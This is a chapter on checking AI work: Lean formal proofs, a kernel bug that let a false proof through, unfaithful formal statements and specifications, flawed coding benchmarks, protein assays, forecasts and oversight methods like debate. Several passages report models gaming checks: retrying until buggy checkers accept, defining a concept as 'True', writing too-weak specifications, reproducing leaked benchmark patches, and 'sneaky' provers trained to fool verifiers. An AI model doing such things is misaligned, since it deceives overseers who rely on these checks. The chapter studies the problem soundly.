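A language model judge may not save experts much work in measuring a model's accuracy. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, using it and correcting for its errors can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. If measuring accuracy would take 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge, it would still take at least 500 with one.

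## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof assistant catches almost all false steps, including ones that referees and judge models miss, provided somebody has written the proof in a formal language and stated the right theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduces the language with a fact about odd numbers. In words, a number is odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, and the square of an odd number is odd. In Lean, slightly adapted, this takes two lines:

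```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n)
```

The first line defines "odd", where ∃ means "there exists". The second line is the *formal statement*, which still needs a proof. The arrow in it means "implies".

On paper, the proof is that if *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. Lean stores this as a *proof object*, which takes the number *k* that shows *n* is odd and returns the number that shows *n*² is odd, 2*k*² + 2*k*, along with the algebra that proves it. If the author had written 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the algebra would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

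People usually type short commands, which a large program expands into a full proof object. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks every inference in that object against the rules of Lean's logic, so bugs in the large program can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library that Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. On page six of its proof, the topologist's model applied a theorem that holds only for compact spaces. If the model had written the proof in Lean, the theorem would have required a proof of compactness as an input, and the model could not have applied it without supplying one.

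Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. Repeated attempts eventually get a wrong answer past an ordinary verifier, but a checker with a sound kernel won't accept an invalid proof however many times the model tries.

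Until recently, writing formal proofs took a prohibitive amount of work. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the only Lean humans wrote for it was the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude's agents stated and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to check whether those theorems are sensible, because the kernel checks that the final theorem follows from them.

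### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files, totaling 17,374,215 lines, and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* gives Alpöge's reasons for not publishing a readable proof. Alpöge had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

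A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish the files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

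**Is the statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Alpöge did not have to write this in Lean, because Mathlib already contained a two-line statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.

**Does the code compile?** This can be hard to check. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof without an error on the day of its release. Dozens of other people soon reported the same.

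**Does it prove that statement?** An author can call any theorem "the Riemann hypothesis". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can redefine the natural numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. The community therefore wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and stated the hypothesis without a proof. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement exactly matched the theorem in Alpöge's library. An author could also assume the conclusion as an axiom, so Sutherland listed every axiom the proof used. There were three, all standard in Lean.

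**Do independent checkers accept the proof?** Sutherland exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte file of plain data, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Nanoda, a kernel written by other programmers in a different language, accepted it in 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Older versions of con-leche and of a similar checker neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one construction it used.

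Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same family of models that had helped write the proof. But nobody has to take the results on trust, because Sutherland published the exported files and instructions for repeating the checks, and other people had run checks of their own.

### A bug in the kernel

Independent checkers are necessary because a kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. An author could use this gap to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

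A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the false proof. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to blind spots shared by the two checkers. De Moura reports, more reassuringly, that the checkers had unrelated bugs and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its author had adapted the buggy part from the official code.

The two unrelated bugs mattered together because the false proof happened to trigger both. An honest mistake would be very unlikely to do this, but a model that keeps trying until every checker accepts its proof might find such a combination. So failed attempts are harmless only if the kernel has no bugs that the model could find. An OpenAI model later helped find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

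Alpöge's proof is still very unlikely to exploit an unknown bug. It would have to exploit one bug in Lean's kernel and another in nanoda, and also be accepted by a checker that has been formally proved sound.

### What the kernel cannot check

A kernel establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive integers and *n* is an integer greater than 2. A straightforward Lean version that covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

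Someone would notice that slip quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. Slips that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a model's attempt to formalise a paper on congruent numbers, which are whole numbers that can be the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers. The model wrote "True" as the definition, which makes every number congruent. Lean would therefore accept a one-line proof that 1 is congruent, although Fermat proved that it isn't. In another attempt, the model formalised only one direction of an "if and only if".

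In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a Lean translation compiles but changes the meaning of the original statement. They had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks, without proofs. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 198 of them. Two judge models rejected 67 of these translations, and a majority of three human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled did not match the meaning of the textbook statement.

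One of the 54 concerned a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. In the textbook, such a set must contain the identity matrix. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version even though it doesn't contain the identity matrix.

Feedback from Lean was partly responsible. When the agent could see Lean's error messages, the share of its translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted rose by only 27 points. The agent was fixing compile errors, and its fixes sometimes changed the meaning.

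Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to Lean's feedback, and over 94% of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these, but two other models reviewed the rejections more closely and found only four real errors, about 1% of the translations that compiled. The other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes or came from defects in the textbook statements.

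The true rate is probably higher than 1%, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also did the first stage of the review, which included its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook statements are easier than research statements, which often need new definitions, and each new definition can introduce an error.

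*M2F* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for careful pipelines. Human experts compared every theorem used as a proof target in its textbook collections with the original text, and none needed changing. The paper still treats this audit as the only real test of whether a formal statement means the same as the original, because a judge model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statement.

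### Who wrote the statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because people who were not involved in the proof had written and vetted the statement long before. Buzzard contrasts this with the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of this theorem. Its statement is a few lines long, but it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Some of these define the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

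According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left one of these groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of error. It is no evidence against a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would then be weaker and still provable.

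Sometimes the formal statement is sound but isn't the theorem people care about. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily assume it did.

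A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translation fails in practice.

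*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it translated 2% of the correct steps and about 19% of the incorrect ones unfaithfully. When a student's mistake prevented a step from compiling, the system sometimes corrected the mistake. A model that formalises its own flawed argument could repair the flaw in the same way. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the checked proof establishes that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

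### Verified software

The same method works for software, with a *specification* in place of the theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so a compiler bug couldn't undermine them. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

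The specifications came from programs that developers had already written to test each library on large numbers of generated inputs. Claude proved that these programs would never crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check, whatever the input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or the same library compiled for a different type of processor.

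They also mostly don't show that the libraries do their jobs. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could satisfy such a specification. "Never crash" is useful partly because it means much the same thing for every program, so nobody has to work out what each library is for. A fuller specification is possible when somebody has already defined the right behaviour precisely. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

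Most programming tasks come with neither a standard nor a formal specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests, to test whether models could use them. In one bug report, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from too few points. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too big would pass.

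Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the tasks without a specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and prove its code against that, it did no better than without a specification. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other models. The most common fault, as in the histogram example, was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. A model that misunderstands a request can therefore write the wrong specification and prove that its code meets it.

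Ma and colleagues also tested their specifications on code known to be wrong. Each specification had to reject the original buggy code and most versions of the correct code with one operation changed. Mathematicians can test definitions similarly. For example, 1 is not a congruent number, so checking whether it counted as one would have exposed the definition that was just "True". Such tests can show that a specification is wrong, but not that it is complete. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what the person who asked for the code intended.

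### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

DeMillo and Lipton think it isn't, for three reasons. The first is that mathematicians often discover what their definitions should be by arguing about proofs. In 1750 Euler stated that the numbers of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*) of a solid satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, *V* − *E* + *F* is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula applied to. If a model had formalised Euler's theorem in 1750, it would have had to choose a definition of a solid before anyone knew which one was needed.

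This is a good objection for new concepts but a weak one for the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning mathematicians settled long ago. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal verification would never find the proof of a truly interesting theorem free of problems. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days after the date on their paper.

Their second reason is that the checker also needs checking, as do the compiler that built it and the computer it runs on. They add that a single false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything, and could spread through all the work that depends on it. The Collatz episode shows that such errors are possible. But a false lemma can spread through the ordinary literature too, and nobody can recheck all of that in half an hour. An independent checker also rechecks the library theorems a proof uses, so a false one would have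 to get past that checker too.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a milder version of this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to know that a theorem is true without studying its proof. By that standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that referees of the original Kepler proof were only "99% certain" after years of work, and formal verification later settled the matter. A Lean proof of a well-vetted statement is usually a better reason to believe a theorem is true than a referee's report.

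The third reason is that an unreadable proof gives mathematicians nothing they can reuse. DeMillo and Lipton say it conveys one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, seems to agree about the mathematics. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that he compiled Claude's proof but thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

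Knowing only that a statement is true can still be useful. Number theorists have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis would let anyone who needs one of them drop the condition. They could do this even if, as DeMillo and Lipton object, nobody goes through the literature systematically removing such conditions. In software, people usually want to know only that a property holds. Somebody who opens an image file needs to know that the decoder won't crash, and has no reason to read the proofs.

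People can still try to understand a proof after a machine has verified it. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, though it assumes thirteen statements without proving them. Its readers already know that the theorem is true, so they aren't spending months on an argument for something false.

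### Work without a formal statement

The argument's second premise was that no mechanical procedure can give reliable verdicts on open-ended tasks. This premise now matters little for much of mathematics, because a model can often write its proof in Lean, so people need to check only the statement. It matters more in fields where proofs are still awkward to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow suspects that formal proofs in theoretical computer science are far longer than the human versions. A reader who had used models to formalise results about simple theoretical computers replied that the formal proofs were about 1,000 times as long.

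Most expert work has no formal statement. Suppose a model recommends a drug for a patient with heart failure. A programmer could formalise parts of this, such as a rule that the dose must not exceed the limit for the patient's weight. To prove that the drug was the best choice, somebody would first have to write down, as axioms, how the drug affects patients like this one and how much the patient minds each side effect. The kernel could then check that the recommendation followed from the axioms, but not that the axioms were true.

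## Tests, experiments and later outcomes

People can check some model outputs by running the code, making the molecule or waiting to see whether the forecast comes true. This kind of check can still work when a model is better than every expert, which is where sandwiching fails, because anyone with a map can measure how far a hurricane ended up from its forecast position. But people infer more than they observe, for example by concluding that a program is correct from its output on ten inputs.

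### How hidden tests score a patch

Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the test inputs are 3 and 5, then 2 and 7. A program that always returns the second number passes both tests.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, applies such tests to real bugs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring:

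1. The model gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the bug was fixed.
2. It writes a change to the code, which programmers call a *patch*.
3. A program runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, or the patch has broken something else.
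4. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Hidden tests can check a model's patch without anyone reading it, so each check takes almost no human effort. Hiding the tests stops the model from writing code that handles only the tested inputs. However, the person who fixed the original bug wrote the tests to check that particular fix.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

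The most common fault was tests that passed only one way of writing the fix. One bug report was about making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The human patch did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests require a function of that name. The name isn't in the bug report, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the bug report. In one case, the human patch had fixed three bugs, and the model was told about only one.

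The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set. A model that fixed every bug but couldn't guess the missing details would therefore score about 84%, and the leading models had already reached 80.9%.

The original patches are public and had got into some models' training data, so those models didn't have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added six points to its score. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the project's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some original patches.

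In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them through good guesses, prior exposure to the answers or tests that were too weak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

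### Wrong patches that pass

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could reveal little about tests that let wrong patches through. The SWE-Bench Pro audit did look for such tests. Human reviewers judged that the tests in 9.4% of all tasks checked too little of the requested feature, while AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed others.

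A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, can also identify problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or a model had written each patch.

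The reported averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the agents' patches that had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the agents' figure by 68%, which gives about 54%, and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that pass.

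This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the maintainers as the verifier, α at 32% and β at zero. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of the patches they should have rejected, the share of acceptable patches would be 47%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption that they never accept a bad patch.

A rejected patch isn't necessarily wrong, though. The maintainers turned down some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that whether a project accepts agents' patches also depends on how well the agents fit into its code review process.

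METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, recorded these faults separately. The researchers reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four of which had passed the hidden tests. None was ready to use. One of the four didn't do what the task required, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Poor formatting and missing documentation were about as common among the four as among the 11 that had failed. With so few patches this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the view that passing the tests is evidence only about what the tests measure. The researchers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the human originals had taken an average of 1.3 hours, so by that measure the agent had still done most of the work.

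The newest model in either study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better. The agents also had only one attempt each, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

The bugs were small, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Even with perfect tests, a high score would be weak evidence that a model could design a large system.

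### Protein designs in the laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a laboratory test of proteins designed by GPT-6.2. Each was a small protein meant to stick to one of five human proteins, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists as PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and ran a *binding assay*, which measures whether a protein sticks to its target. It found evidence of binding for 35 of them, or 10.9%.

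An expert might struggle to tell from reading the designs which 35 worked, but an assay can identify them. An 11% hit rate is also less of a problem here than it would be for mathematical proofs, because the laboratory can discard the failures without a specialist reading each one.

The assay can still be wrong. Some proteins stick to almost anything, so a signal may not mean that the design fits its target. If, for illustration, the assay wrongly reported binding for 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 hits would be false. Such errors matter more for targets with few hits. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives 18 hits for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. The TrkA hit could easily be a mistake, but it is very unlikely that all 18 IL-17A hits are. Repeating the assay would remove random errors, and testing the hits against unrelated proteins would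 identify those that stick to almost anything.

It is also unclear how much GPT-6.2 contributed to these results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) explains that specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these designs and chose which ones to test, so 10.9% is the hit rate of the whole process. The article compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The choice of targets may explain much of that difference, since one target produced over half of the hits.

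In a second experiment, the models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies. Of the 182 new sequences, 128 (70%) bound, a much higher rate than in the first experiment. This task was probably easier, because the models started from proteins that already worked.

A drug against IL-17A, a signalling protein that promotes inflammation, has to stop the signal as well as bind to the protein. A protein could bind to the wrong side of IL-17A and leave the signal unchanged. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety are still to come. These take longer and cost more than binding tests, and they can also miss problems. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will harm no one in a trial of 1,000 patients.

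Computer evaluations are faster, but they don't involve making the protein. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a given structure, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. 凤凰网科技 notes that these results have not yet been confirmed in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* had earlier described such evaluations as often "of limited value", because higher scores may not carry over to the real world.

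### Scoring hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast predicts where the storm's centre will be at set times, up to about five days ahead. Afterwards, meteorologists measure how far the real storm was from each forecast position. They estimate the real position from satellites, radar and aircraft, and the errors in that estimate are small compared with those in a five-day forecast.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days ahead. The model had also done better at most forecast lengths in 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

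Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the Center's forecasters are among the best in the world and have been using DeepMind's model since last year. So even with the model's help, experts did worse on average than the model alone. No panel of experts could have established this by reading the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

But the score covers only the storm's position, and part of the gap is deliberate. Lowry explains that the Center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves every six hours. DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, but at first its forecasts shifted far more. The two might rank differently on a score that also counted steadiness.

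A model can also predict one quantity well and another badly. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's model did, but it predicted their strength less accurately than the historical average would have. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut this error by two-thirds when its developers tested it on the 2025 storms. DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts of storm strength in 2026.

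Forecasts of single storms attract more attention than average accuracy over many storms, but they are weaker evidence. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted a track toward southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, as it did. With enough models running, one will often be right about a given storm by luck, so the case for DeepMind's model depends on its results over two seasons. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, stresses how much the AI models differ.

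### Why a thirty-year forecast is different

Comparing forecasters requires many events because the worse forecaster often scores better on a single one. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while an overconfident one says 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster scores 0.01 and the other scores 0.09.

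| | Says 70% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average over many events | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster has a 70% chance of scoring better on any one event, despite having the worse average score. The difference in averages would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 80 independent events.

Hurricane forecasters can collect results at that rate, although forecasts for the same storm aren't independent of one another. If someone used a model to make 80 thirty-year policy forecasts today, the results would all arrive in 2056, when nobody would be using the model anymore. The forecasts wouldn't be independent either, since one war or financial crisis could affect most of the results.

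Testing a language model on the past doesn't solve this. A model trained on text up to 2026 has learned what happened to the policies of 1996, just as GPT-5.2 had learned some of SWE-bench's answers. Researchers would need a model trained only on older text, which would be a different model from the one they wanted to evaluate.

Waiting thirty years might not settle the question because, as with the rent cap forecast, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. A policy forecast, unlike a storm forecast, can also change its own outcome. If a model predicts a pension crisis, the government raises the retirement age in response, and no crisis occurs, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong.

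A one-off strategic decision has the same problem. If a company buys a rival on a model's advice and then loses money, it can't tell whether it would have lost more without the purchase. The advice could also have been sound and the company unlucky, and with only one decision, the company can't average out the effect of luck.

### Acting before the result

| Check | Cost | Delay | What it covers | Must people act first? |
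|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden software tests | Very low once somebody has written them | Minutes | The behaviour that the tests try | Rarely |
| Binding assay | Laboratory work for every design | Probably weeks | Whether a protein binds its target | No |
| Hurricane's actual path | Low, because meteorologists track storms anyway | Up to five days | The storm's position | Yes |
| Result of a thirty-year policy | Decades of data collection | Thirty years | What happened under the policy chosen | Yes |

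A programmer can test a patch before using it, and a company can assay a protein before developing it further, so these checks can stop a wrong output before it does harm. People can't wait for the outcome of a hurricane forecast, because they have to decide whether to evacuate before the storm arrives. But the outcome helps them decide how far to trust the next forecast, if the next storm is like earlier ones and the developers haven't changed the model much.

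Judging a model by its track record also works only if people can recover from a few mistakes while the record builds up. A city can recover from one unnecessary evacuation, but a government that follows a model's advice on a nuclear confrontation may not get a second chance. Even a long record on smaller disputes might not show how reliable the model's advice would be in that situation.

People can sometimes use an experiment to answer a question that would otherwise depend on a single, slow outcome. A city could introduce a rent cap in a random half of its districts and compare housebuilding between the two halves. This would provide the comparison that a citywide cap lacks, and the first results might arrive within a few years. But builders might move to the districts without a cap, which they couldn't do if the cap covered the whole city. The experiment would then overstate how much a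 citywide cap reduces building, and it would still provide little evidence about the effects after thirty years.

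## Helping human judges with other models

Much expert work has no answer key, formal statement or experiment that could settle whether it is right, so a person has to judge it. Researchers hope that, with the right help, people can judge work they couldn't judge alone. A model can give people information that they use to reach their own verdict, or it can give them a verdict to copy. If the model is usually right, both will raise people's accuracy, but people who copy its verdicts will also copy its mistakes.

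### Four kinds of help

In *critique*, a second model lists possible flaws in the ten-page proof, and the topologist checks each one. If the list includes the missing compactness argument on page six, the topologist can check that claim instead of searching all ten pages for the flaw.

Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques. But summaries are much easier to check than research mathematics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but gave answers that were harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether models will get better at criticising as fast as their answers get harder to criticise.

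In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. One model might say that the proof fails on page six, and the other might reply that the spaces are compact because they are closed and bounded. The first could then point out that this rule holds in ordinary finite-dimensional space but can fail in infinitely many dimensions. The topologist then only has to determine which kind of space the proof is about. Researchers mostly intend debate as a training method, in which the developer rewards the winner to give each model an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

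*Decomposition* splits a question into parts that are easier to check. A model might have the topologist check whether the theorem on page six requires compactness, whether these spaces are compact, and whether the lemma on page three states the result used on page eight. The model then combines the topologist's answers into a verdict. This fails if the list of checks leaves out the part that is wrong.

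*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* gives an example of such a failure. The researchers had a model split up 191 questions on which it had low confidence and ask people about the parts it was least sure of. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions and 25 points on questions about long stories, but did not improve on spotting deception. The parts apparently covered the topic of the conversation but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

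*Prover–verifier training* changes how the first model writes, so that its work is easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe a version that Kirchner and colleagues tested in 2024 on grade-school mathematics:

1. The developer rewards a "helpful" prover for correct solutions.
2. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that look convincing.
3. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the two apart.

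The verifier can easily confuse a solution that skips a step with a sneaky one, so training rewards the helpful prover for spelling the step out. In the topologist's case, a model trained this way should write down why the spaces are compact, or reveal that it can't. The training made solutions easier to check but slightly less accurate. It is unclear whether this would carry over to research, where a small verifier may be unable to follow even a well-written argument.

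### What help did to 416 raters

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested help for human judges on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether a robot's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, and whether statements about various cultures were true. The 416 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, made 35,613 judgements. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

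Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. They were often right about different questions:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 78.0%. Human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with Sonnet's, while the errors of Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60 with Sonnet's. So on these tasks, a few non-specialists were a more independent check on Sonnet than another leading model was. This is evidence for keeping people involved even when they are no more accurate than the available judge models.

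The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks and suggested answers where its confidence was high. Raters could edit those answers, and they completed the remaining subtasks themselves.

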